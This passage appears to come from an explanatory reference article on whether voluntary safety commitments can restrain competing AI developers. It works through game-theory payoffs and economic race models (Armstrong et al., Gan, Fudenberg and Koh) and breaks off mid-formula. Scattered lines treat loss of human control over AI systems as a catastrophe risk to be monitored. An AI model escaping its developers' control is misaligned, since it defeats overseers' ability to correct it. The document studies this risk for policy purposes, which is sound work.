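# Competition between AI developers and the limits of voluntary safety commitments

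## The argument that no AI developer can hold back alone

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading American ones are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for (such as help with making biological weapons) and what it will do if it finds them. A typical framework contains if-then commitments, which are promises to apply a stated safeguard, or to stop, once a model reaches a stated capability. A commitment is voluntary when no law enforces it and the company can change it. A mandate is a legal duty, backed by penalties, for every developer it covers. Much of the debate over AI regulation concerns whether voluntary commitments can substitute for mandates while the companies compete hard.

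AI companies made their best-known safety promises in three rounds. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google and OpenAI, promised the Biden White House that they would test models before release, guard unreleased models against theft and report publicly on their models' capabilities. The text, archived by AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), presents the promises as a step toward legislation. Sixteen companies, some of them from China, South Korea and the Gulf, went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they promised to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds of intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep it below the threshold. On 29 September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the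 White House Accord, a one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

### Five premises

The case against relying on such promises rests on a claim about competition. Laid out in steps, it runs like this:

1. Safety costs a developer time or money.
2. The gain from speed is private, while the harm is shared.
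3. No developer can bind its rivals.
4. A developer revises a promise when keeping it becomes costly.
5. Only a uniform, enforced rule changes these incentives.
6. Therefore promises made one company at a time will give way, and lasting restraint needs a mandate.

Much of this argument appears in Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024). Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, and Blair Levin warned there of a "race to the bottom". They wrote that without universal, enforceable standards, some companies will cut corners for profit and leave the rest of society to bear the consequences. The argument's premises are claims about how companies behave, so evidence could disprove any of them.

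Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, more or less disputes that safety costs developers money. At the White House he said that trust and innovation do not conflict and that safety is how a company earns trust, Basu reported. If he is right, careful developers should recover their spending from customers, and the companies that test most should gain market share, or at least release models as often as the others. Some safety work surely does pay for itself, since no business wants a model that leaks its files. But the argument that no developer can hold back alone depends only on the safety measures that do not pay for themselves, above all delaying the release of a finished model, which means forgoing revenue. Meta's position is that even a month's delay could lose the United States its lead, according to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues,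 2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that his company has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of safety. Companies have their own reasons to advertise such sacrifices, so dated figures would be stronger evidence than his statement.

Economists call a harm that falls on outsiders an externality. The second premise would fail if the company that caused the harm also bore it, either because courts made it pay or because it lost more from departing customers than it had gained by hurrying. Researchers can study this for small accidents by comparing a developer's revenue before and after an incident with that of its rivals. No such record exists for a catastrophe, and no company could pay the damages. Still, a developer's owners and staff live in the same world as everyone else,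 so they would bear some of the harm themselves, and the size of their share matters a good deal to the argument.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) concedes the premise that no developer can bind its rivals. He proposed three steps for slowing the growth of AI capabilities, and Anthropic could take only the first alone. Common limits on the rate of progress would require the other companies to take part, and he noted that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government help. An enforceable contract between competitors would refute the premise, as would effective pressure on all of them from a supplier they depend on, such as a chipmaker.

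The argument also assumes that developers will weaken their promises under competitive pressure. The signatories at Seoul reserved the right to change their approaches as the science developed, provided they explained the changes in public. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if safety research fell too far behind. Semafor reported that one executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments with competitors "blazing ahead". This is only one case, but the stated reason is the one the argument predicts. Evidence against the premise would be a promise that a developer kept after it became a competitive disadvantage, even though it was easy to drop. Promises that companies kept while they carried no disadvantage are not evidence either way. Some revisions also have other causes, since a developer may learn that a test measured the wrong thing. If competitive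 pressure is the cause, revisions should mostly loosen a framework and cluster around rivals' releases.

The argument depends most on its fifth premise, which the word "only" makes very strong. Wheeler and Levin support it on the grounds that a voluntary code is as good as its weakest link and that nobody enforces it. The premise would be false if an unenforced code had led firms in even one industry to do something costly that they would not otherwise have done. A uniform law that failed because inspectors could not detect violations, or because the important developers were in another country, would not refute the premise, but it would show that a mandate can be necessary without being enough.

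### Two developers, two games

Whether developers can keep holding back without a law depends on how large the gains and harms are, and a simple game shows when they can. Two developers each choose either to hold, meaning that they slow down or add safeguards, or to race. The payoffs are invented, and the row developer's is listed first in each pair.

| | Column holds | Column races |
|---|---|---|
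| Row holds | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Row races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column developer holds, the row developer gets 3 by holding and 4 by racing. If the column developer races, the row developer gets 0 by holding and 1 by racing. Racing is better by one point in either case, and the same is true for the column developer, so both race and each gets 1 when each could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because a developer that is certain its rival will hold still gains by racing.

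Now cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2 and leave everything else alone.

| | Column holds | Column races |
|---|---|---|
| Row holds | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Row races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The row developer now does better by matching the column developer. If the column developer holds, the row developer gets 3 by holding and 2 by racing, and if the column developer races, it gets 0 by holding and 1 by racing. Both holding and both racing are therefore stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each developer expects the other to do. If the row developer believes its rival will hold with probability *p*, holding is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding is better when 3*p* > 1 + *p*, that is, when *p* is above one half. This is an assurance game, in which trust, or anything that gives developers a reason for it, may serve in place of a law. Amodei's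 first step was to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside examiners with lasting, employee-like access to a developer. He called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

The two tables differ only in the lone racer's payoff, which can be written as 3 + *g* − *h*, where *g* is the private gain from being ahead and *h* is the part of the added danger that falls on the racer itself. In the prisoner's dilemma *g* is one point larger than *h*, and in the assurance game it is one point smaller. The second premise is therefore too loose, because shared harm gives a developer a reason to race alone only if its gain exceeds its own portion of that harm. Nobody has measured either quantity for a frontier developer, and two companies that judge the danger differently may be playing different games. If one thinks the danger is small, it may have the payoffs of the first table, while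 another that thinks the danger is large has those of the second. The first company then races whatever the other does. The second would prefer to hold back, but it foresees this and races too.

Trust is also harder when there are more developers. Suppose there are six, each decides independently, and holding back is worthwhile only if all the others do too. If a developer thinks each of its five rivals has a 90 per cent chance of holding back, it should put the chance that all five will at about 59 per cent, which is just enough to justify holding back under the payoffs above. If it thinks each has an 80 per cent chance, the combined chance falls to about 33 per cent, and racing is the better choice.

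A penalty can change the prisoner's dilemma so that holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does. If a rule takes two points from any developer that races, a lone racer gets 2 instead of 4, and two racers get −1 each. The rule must be uniform, because if it covers only the row developer, that company holds back and gets 0 while its rival races and gets 4. Enforcement matters just as much. If a racer has only a one-in-ten chance of incurring a five-point penalty, its expected payoff falls by half a point, and racing is still the better choice.

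### Three meanings of "mandate"

People who argue about mandates often have different laws in mind. The mildest laws require developers to publish their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents. Anthropic supported laws of this type in California, New York and Illinois, according to Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Disclosure does not change the payoffs of racing unless customers or investors react to what they read. It mainly changes what developers know about one another. This knowledge can be decisive in an assurance game but has no effect in a prisoner's dilemma.

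A legal duty to follow its own framework makes a company's promise binding. This answers the worry that the company will break its promise under competitive pressure, at least until it rewrites the framework. But because each company writes its own framework, a developer with a strict one risks a penalty for breaking it, while a rival with a vague one risks very little. Competition may then push developers to write vaguer frameworks.

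A burden-of-proof rule requires a developer to show that a system is acceptably safe before training or releasing it. The developer usually does this with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. This kind of mandate fits the fifth premise most closely, since it holds all developers to one standard and stops any that fail to meet it. It is also the most demanding for regulators, who must be able to judge the evidence.

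Mandatory testing can differ from a burden-of-proof rule in how it treats inconclusive results. In the June essay, Amodei proposed that qualified third parties test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Government could then block a model if it found the risks unacceptable. He based the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. If the authorities must establish danger before they can block a release, a developer can release a model after inconclusive tests, whereas a burden-of-proof rule would prevent the release.

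### Four positions

Wheeler wants binding rules that apply to every developer, but he would give industry a large role. Under the proposal in his 2024 essay with Levin, companies and civil society would develop the standards under supervision, the market would reward firms that exceed them, and government would check compliance and impose penalties. He kept to that view in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), and in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) he objected that the accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) also holds that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

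Amodei believes in a race to the top, in which one developer's good practice pushes rivals to copy it. He says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, that he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and that after a few have done it those companies take an interest in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. If the effect is as strong as he thinks, a developer can influence rivals it cannot bind. He grants that the race to the bottom is real, and that leading the field gives a company more influence but also speeds the field up. He also calls for legislation, and his November essay lists risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of AI progress among the elements of a future statute. The political scientist Dave Karpf accepts that commercial incentives make the dangers worse, but in *Who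 Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, favours an industry standards body. Under Google's own plan for one, as Pielemeier and colleagues describe it, industry would fund the body and government would supervise it. Developers would certify their own compliance before releasing a significantly more capable model, and auditors would at first mainly check whether a company had followed its own stated process. Google presents this as certification, not as a power for officials to block a release at their discretion.

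Others prefer self-regulation to mandates. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the accord, also known as the Joint Commitment, a positive step in many ways but found that it left questions open (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026). His colleague Kevin Frazier would reserve new governance for clear market failures and for cases in which uncertainty about the rules holds up important development (*A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, 2026). Harm to outsiders is a standard example of market failure, so someone who applies this test and still opposes a mandate presumably doubts the second premise, or doubts that government would do better.

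The Trump administration has taken the same side, though it has wavered. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will stick to a self-regulatory framework, and the president praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Yet the accord mentions possible future laws. In May, after Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from the public over safety concerns, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful new models.

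## Economic models of what one developer's restraint achieves

A game with two players and two choices can show that racing benefits a developer, but not how much safer the world becomes when one developer slows down and its rivals do not. Estimating that requires a model that includes a range of trade-offs between speed and safety and specifies what determines who wins the race and what causes a disaster.

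### The first race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

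Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If all choose the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that trims its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to a rival. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Gain and loss balance at

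*s* = *µ* / (*en*),

or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half and five teams choose one fifth, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent. More rivals make the race more dangerous because a team with little chance of winning has little to lose by cutting corners.

Extra teams also add danger when all teams know each other's capability. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and if capability matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams makes a weak winner less likely. At *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 5, their formula gives a 3 per cent chance of disaster with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

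Their more surprising result is that knowing about capabilities can increase the risk. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, because both choose full safety. The risk is 33 per cent if each knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if each knows both, because a leader that can see a rival close behind reduces its precautions to stay ahead. At low enmity, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, but neither is ever safer than complete ignorance.

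This result suggests that disclosure may not calm a race, but it depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which a lead improves a state's chances but does not guarantee victory. In this model, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead nearly guarantees victory. States that learn they are far apart compete less, and in less decisive races this improves safety more than corner-cutting by states that learn they are close reduces it.

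In the 2013 model, a losing team cannot cause a disaster, although real rivals can. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed for this, the race became more dangerous. Safety then benefits everyone, so each side would rather leave the precautions to the other.

### Research, danger and the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models how this shared danger affects competing companies. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

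The model assumes that compute doubles every six months regardless of what any developer does, and that quadrupling the compute spent on research only doubles its pace. A developer that halves the share of its compute spent on research, from 50 to 25 per cent, therefore finishes only 4.1 months later, in 22.1 months instead of 18.

Catastrophe here means a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. The hazard is the chance per month of catastrophe at a given time. Part of it comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and part from each step up to a stronger model. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both parts. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts all later hazard to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. Delay also adds risk, because a slower developer spends more months exposed at each capability level. The monthly hazards add up to a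 cumulative hazard *H*, and the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − exp(−*H*). At full speed, *H* is 1.39, so the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent.

When *N* developers move at the same pace, each developer's research creates 1/*N* of the industry's hazard. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all of them have at stake.

If no catastrophe happens, every developer keeps a basic value *B*, and one of them also wins a prize *Π*, the rewards of commercial leadership. Each month of head start over a rival multiplies a developer's odds of winning against that rival by exp(*κ*), where *κ* measures how sensitive the contest is to timing. Gan sets *κ* at 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A developer that finished a year ahead of two rivals who finished together would have a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if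 all three finished together.

### The hurdle for one more month

Let *V*, which Gan calls the value of a month, be the amount by which cumulative hazard falls if every developer takes one more month. If just one of the *N* developers delays, hazard falls by *V*/*N*, because only its own research is slower.

The delay costs that developer *r*, the monthly discount rate, since its payoff arrives later. It also costs some chance of the prize. Starting from equal odds of 1/*N*, a month's delay lowers the developer's probability of winning by *κ*(*N* − 1)/*N*². Multiply this by *Π*, divide by the developer's expected payoff of *Π*/*N* + *B*, and the loss comes to a fraction *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* of that payoff, where *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The developer accepts the month if

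*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*,

or, multiplying through by *N*,

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Under a common rule, which applies the same limit to every developer at once, hazard falls by the full *V*. No developer's odds of winning change, because they all arrive together. The only loss is *r*, and the industry accepts the month if *V* ≥ *r*.

With three developers, a discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month and a prize worth half the industry's value, the racing developer's hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month. Under the common rule the hurdle is 0.25 per cent, so a racing developer requires a cut in hazard 33 times as large before it will wait another month. In the baseline case, *V* is larger the faster everyone goes. Developers therefore slow down until *V* falls to the hurdle, and they stop slowing sooner when the hurdle is high.

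The formula also separates the effects of private gain from speed and shared harm, which the argument for mandates tends to treat as one. If the prize no longer depended on timing but the danger remained shared, developers would put 0.33 per cent of their compute into research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 12 per cent. If the contest remained but each developer counted all the danger from its own research, as perfect legal liability might make it do, they would put in 3.1 per cent, and the chance would be 33 per cent. In the assumed race, where both forces are present, the chance is 50 per cent. The two effects multiply because a developer that counts only a third of the danger it creates in effect gives triple weight to every private gain from speed.

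### When only one developer slows down

Gan then compares the race, a common rule, and unilateral restraint, in which one developer slows down while its rivals remain unconstrained.

| Arrangement | Research share (% of compute) | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| One adopts the common rule's pace alone | 0.06 for one, 35 for its rivals | 69 for one, about 20 for its rivals | 57 |
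| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7 | 30 | 47 |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |

When the lone developer almost stops its capability research, the chance of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points. That is 27 per cent of the reduction the same pace would achieve if every developer were bound to it. Its rivals reduce their research from 50 to 35 per cent, but this delays them by only about two months under the model's formula for arrival dates.

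Most of the 18 points come from the restrained developer's own research and few from its influence on others. Had the rivals stayed at 50 per cent, the formula for the industry's hazard would still give a chance of catastrophe of about 61 per cent, so their response accounts for about four points. The restrained developer is responsible for a third of the hazard but achieves less than a third of the gain from a common rule, because when the danger is this high the other two would probably cause a catastrophe anyway. Measured in cumulative hazard, which is additive, the lone developer achieves about two fifths of the common rule's reduction.

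With milder restraint, a lone developer achieves only a slightly larger share of what all three could achieve together. If one developer cuts its research to 10 per cent, its rivals reduce theirs to 46 per cent and the chance of catastrophe falls to 68 per cent, compared with 52 per cent if all three cut to 10 per cent. The lone cut therefore achieves 30 per cent of the reduction in risk that the shared cut would.

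Whether rivals slow down depends on the prize. When one developer drops back, each of the others becomes more likely to win and so has more to lose in a catastrophe, but a little extra speed may also improve its chances more because the field is smaller. Gan shows that when the race is nearly equal, rivals respond to a small step back by slowing down if *Π*/*B* is greater than *N*(*N* − 2) and by speeding up if it is smaller. The baseline, with three developers and *Π*/*B* = 3, is exactly on this boundary, so rivals don't respond to a small step back and slow down only after a large one.

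Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about influence. The companies in their model divide scarce resources between speed and safety. According to a summary by their school, UChicago Harris (2026), if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well, and all may end up better off. Of all these results, this is the closest to Amodei's race to the top, although it works by reducing pressure on rivals, not through recruits or reputation. The result depends heavily on the commitment being convincing, and rivals have reason to discount a voluntary one.

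They would be right to do so in Gan's model, even if all three developers had made the same promise. At the common rule's pace, a month is worth only 0.25 per cent, while each developer's private hurdle is still 8.3 per cent. As in any prisoner's dilemma, each would gain by speeding up even if it were certain that the others would not.

### More developers, more danger

Adding competitors raises the private hurdle. In Gan's baseline, the hurdle is 5.0 per cent a month with two developers, 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. The research share rises from 11 per cent with two developers to 50 with three and 95 with four, the maximum the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 per cent to 75 and then 81. These figures assume that the industry's hazard at a given pace stays the same as developers join. If each new developer instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, research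 shares can fall, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts resources toward speed. They also find that above a critical number of companies, each one races even though it expects reaching artificial general intelligence to leave it worse off. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well compete and hope to win. That would explain why some executives warn of disaster and ask for regulation while continuing to race. Their calls for regulation may be sincere, since a common rule would free them from a race they would rather not run.

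The same critical number complicates the design of such a rule. Giving every company more resources always brings the technology sooner, but in a market with few companies it can also make the technology safer, because they can spend on both speed and safety. In such a market, a uniform cap on computing power could make the technology less safe.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of moving first can lead companies to deploy AI too early, but also that a company may hold back to learn from its rivals' experiments at no cost to itself, which can result in too little deployment. The claim that developers lose by waiting is therefore an assumption about the market that need not hold for every product.

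### Safety spending without a speed limit

Many proposed rules would require developers to do more safety work without limiting their speed. Gan tests this by raising the share of compute that every developer must devote to safety from 5 to 25 per cent. The developers respond by racing harder, putting the remaining 75 per cent into capability research and leaving none for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 per cent. Adding a common limit on speed to the same safety requirement would reduce it to 4.1 per cent.

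Better safety research has a similar effect. If each month of it produced a quarter more knowledge and developers kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But developers would raise their research share from 50 to 61 per cent, so the chance would fall only to 66 per cent. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled 26 to 34 per cent of the benefit.

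This is the basis of Gan's verdict on the White House Accord, whose controls and audits concern safety and set no limit on pace. Audits could reduce the danger by making developers do more or better safety work, but each developer would still gain as much from going faster. Turning the accord into law would not change that, because a law that mandates a process can bind every developer and still leave them racing. However, on these figures, the 21-point fall from a modest duty on every developer is slightly more than one developer achieves by almost halting its research.

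Publication affects speed directly. If every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, all of them work from the same frontier and none can get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each developer's research also advances everyone's frontier, so each takes into account all the danger its research adds. Both parts of the extra hurdle therefore vanish, and developers choose the pace that the common rule would set, without anyone imposing a limit.

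This does not contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes races more dangerous. Their teams learn how far ahead a rival is, whereas Gan's developers receive what the rival has found. But complete, immediate publication is a distant prospect. A late release gives the publisher a head start, and secret research brings back the contest. Published findings would also reach developers abroad. A company with a lucrative lead would be unlikely to publish everything unless forced to. Still, publication is a counterexample to the premise that only a uniform, enforced limit changes the incentives. Making the contest less decisive would also help. Halving *κ* cuts the research share to 8 per cent and the chance of catastrophe to 49 per cent.

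### Where the numbers come from

Gan took the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three companies from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026 that offers the figures "for the sake of example". The 40 per cent risk under a regime of safety cases, which Gan used to fix how fast safety research reduces danger, comes from the same source. The 6 per cent under a common rule and the 57 per cent under unilateral restraint follow from these inputs and are not Gan's estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

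Gan did not observe the strength of the contest, *κ*, either, but assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research and chose *κ* to produce that share. Discounting and shared danger supply only 0.75 of the hurdle's 8.3 per cent, so the contest had to supply the rest, and its dominance largely follows from the assumed share. If the prize made up a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, with *κ* unchanged, developers would put 8.4 per cent of their compute into capability research and the chance of catastrophe would be 48.7 per cent. Data on how much business a developer loses when a rival releases a comparable model first would help to estimate *κ*.

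The results also depend on the level of danger. Gan recalculated the model with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule lowers that chance to 3.8 per cent, so the gap between racing and the rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The racing hurdle falls to 1.7 per cent a month, about seven times the hurdle under the common rule. Unilateral restraint looks a little better in this case. According to the formula for the industry's hazard, a lone developer at the common rule's pace would achieve about 31 per cent of the rule's gain even if its rivals did not respond at all.

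Below about 12 per cent, the calibration breaks down. At 10 per cent, a month's delay by racing developers is worth so little that impatience and shared danger alone would push them past the assumed speed, even with no prize to win. Surveys of AI researchers, which Gan cites, give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent. These estimates aren't specific to a full-speed takeoff, so the comparison is loose, but anyone who accepts them should not rely on the 8.3 figure.

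A more basic assumption is that waiting makes AI safer. In the model, safety knowledge grows at a constant monthly rate, however weak current AI systems are. If it did not grow at all, delay would only add months of exposure, so racing developers would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to. The AI Futures Project argues that time is worth more late in the takeoff, when smarter AI can help with alignment and governance. If so, a constant rate may overstate what developers gain by waiting at the start. Development also nearly stops for most of the 69 months. The version that caps delay at 12 months is probably closer to what a legislature would pass, and it leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

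A common rule for American companies would also leave foreign developers unconstrained. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, adds a rival country six months behind the leader. The rival initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's ideas, but it has fewer left to copy as it catches up, so it would need 12 months to close the gap if the leader stopped. That gives a government some room to slow its own industry. However, two of the paper's domestic rules, a monthly ceiling on risk and a ban on using the newest models for AI research, reduce the danger from the leader's own development but increase the danger to the world as a whole. They delay the leader late in the takeoff, which lets the rival catch up when AI is most capable.

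These results do not test the arguments for voluntary leadership. The model of competing companies leaves customer revenue out of a developer's payoff, and nobody in it can choose a product or an employer for its safety record. It therefore cannot refute Jensen Huang's view that safety earns trust, or Amodei's that good practice spreads through recruits and customers. It also assumes that all developers face the same payoffs and agree about the danger, whereas real developers differ on both.

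Developers in the model also fix their research shares for the whole period, so none can slow down for a month, see whether its rivals follow, and speed up again if they don't. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can watch and respond to one another, and finds that at high levels of danger, a company prefers to stop if its rival stops too.

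## Models in which competing developers slow down by choice

Amodei called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Soon afterwards, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. In their model, companies can change speed at any time.

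### A race against a rising safety threshold

Two companies each choose at every moment how fast to increase their capabilities, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. When that company is above the threshold, both companies face a risk of disaster that grows with its distance from the threshold, and a disaster ends both companies' profits for good. Until then, each company's profits rise at rate *α* with its own capability and fall at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's.

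Fudenberg and Koh call their main form of restraint the pacing profile. The company that is behind races until it catches up. The leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold, then stops until the threshold or its rival catches up. If that distance is zero, the leader moves with the threshold at speed *g*. Once the companies are level, they race up to the threshold if they are below it, then follow it together. If they are a little above it, both pause until it reaches them. If they are too far above it, they race forever, because the lost growth and continued danger from waiting would outweigh its benefits.

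The simplest case has a constant risk *λ* per unit of time anywhere above the threshold. When both companies slow from full speed to *g*, each one's profits grow more slowly by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), since it loses some growth of its own but suffers less from its rival's. In return, the risk disappears. Pacing together is therefore at least as good as racing together if

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

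A leader that slows down alone, against a rival that will race regardless, gives up the full (1 − *g*)*α*. Perpetual racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither company gains by changing its plan alone, if

*λ* ≤ (1 − *g*)*α*.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint pacing is not. Between the cutoffs both are equilibria, and above 1 only pacing is. For a risk that grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant risk that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the growing risk does.

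The middle range works like an assurance game, and executives have described their own position in similar terms. Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* that at Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and Amodei said he would prefer it.

Below the lower cutoff, companies race because both earn more that way, not because they are caught in a prisoner's dilemma. If each sees the other's progress immediately, pacing together from the threshold onward is an equilibrium whenever both prefer it to racing. Society may still want them to slow down, because the companies in the model count only their own profits. But the companies would not want a pacing agreement, so a government would have to overrule them.

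Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient companies all favour pacing, but they don't guarantee it. If risk rises in proportion to distance from the threshold, perpetual racing can still be an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

### How a leader lets its rival catch up

In one of the paper's examples, the leader has a capability of 0.20, which is at the safety threshold, and the follower has 0.10. With *α*, *β* and *g* as above and an effective hazard of 0.9, both pacing and racing are equilibria. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader slows to half speed while the follower races. After 0.2 units of time they are level at 0.30, and both then move at half speed along the threshold, without danger.

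Under Fudenberg and Koh's payoff formula, this path is worth about 0.370 to the leader, measured against its initial rate of profit. Racing from the start is worth less, at 0.345. But if the follower keeps racing after it catches up, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety, and its payoff is only 0.340. The follower races at first in both cases, so its behaviour before it catches up doesn't show whether it will slow down afterwards.

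### When rivals cannot see each other's progress

Because AI companies use models internally before releasing them, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new capability becomes visible to the rival, earns money and creates risk only after a lag *L*. A company that secretly races while its rival paces can therefore build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before the rival notices. The rival can then start racing, but it can't close the gap if the first company keeps racing.

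For dangers between the two cutoffs, pacing can last only if the lag is short enough. With a constant risk of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.61 units of time. With a risk of 0.6, the maximum is only 0.09. In this range, both companies may prefer pacing but be unable to sustain it, so concealment brings back the problem that immediate visibility had removed. If the effective hazard is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium at any lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by tracking internal models. They assume that a model is harmless until release, which leaves out theft and loss of control inside the company. Those risks are further reasons to monitor internal models.

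Faster detection can also undermine restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and each company learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. Each also suspects that its rival may be irrational and will never stop. In one example, stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever, but each company sees only an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational. If the average delay is longer than about 2.3 units of time, rational companies can both stop at once. If it is between about 0.56 and 2.3, each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If it is shorter still, stopping first is an acceptable risk, because a rational rival will soon see this and follow.

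### When a pause suits two rival countries

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a game between two countries to dispute the claim, often made by critics, that no country would keep to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every economically relevant domain. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

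Each country chooses once, either to pause or to race. Racing makes a country more likely to win, but a country that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the technology. A country that pauses may still win, and if it does, it keeps control. If neither country loses control, the winner receives 1 and the loser receives 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If either country loses control, both lose *C*.

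A further quantity, *σ*, represents uncertainty about the technology. When *σ* is small, a small gain in speed nearly decides the race. For equally capable countries, a pause is the best response to a pause if

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*B*)) / 0.30 − 1, where *B* = 0.15/*σ*,

and the best response even to a race if

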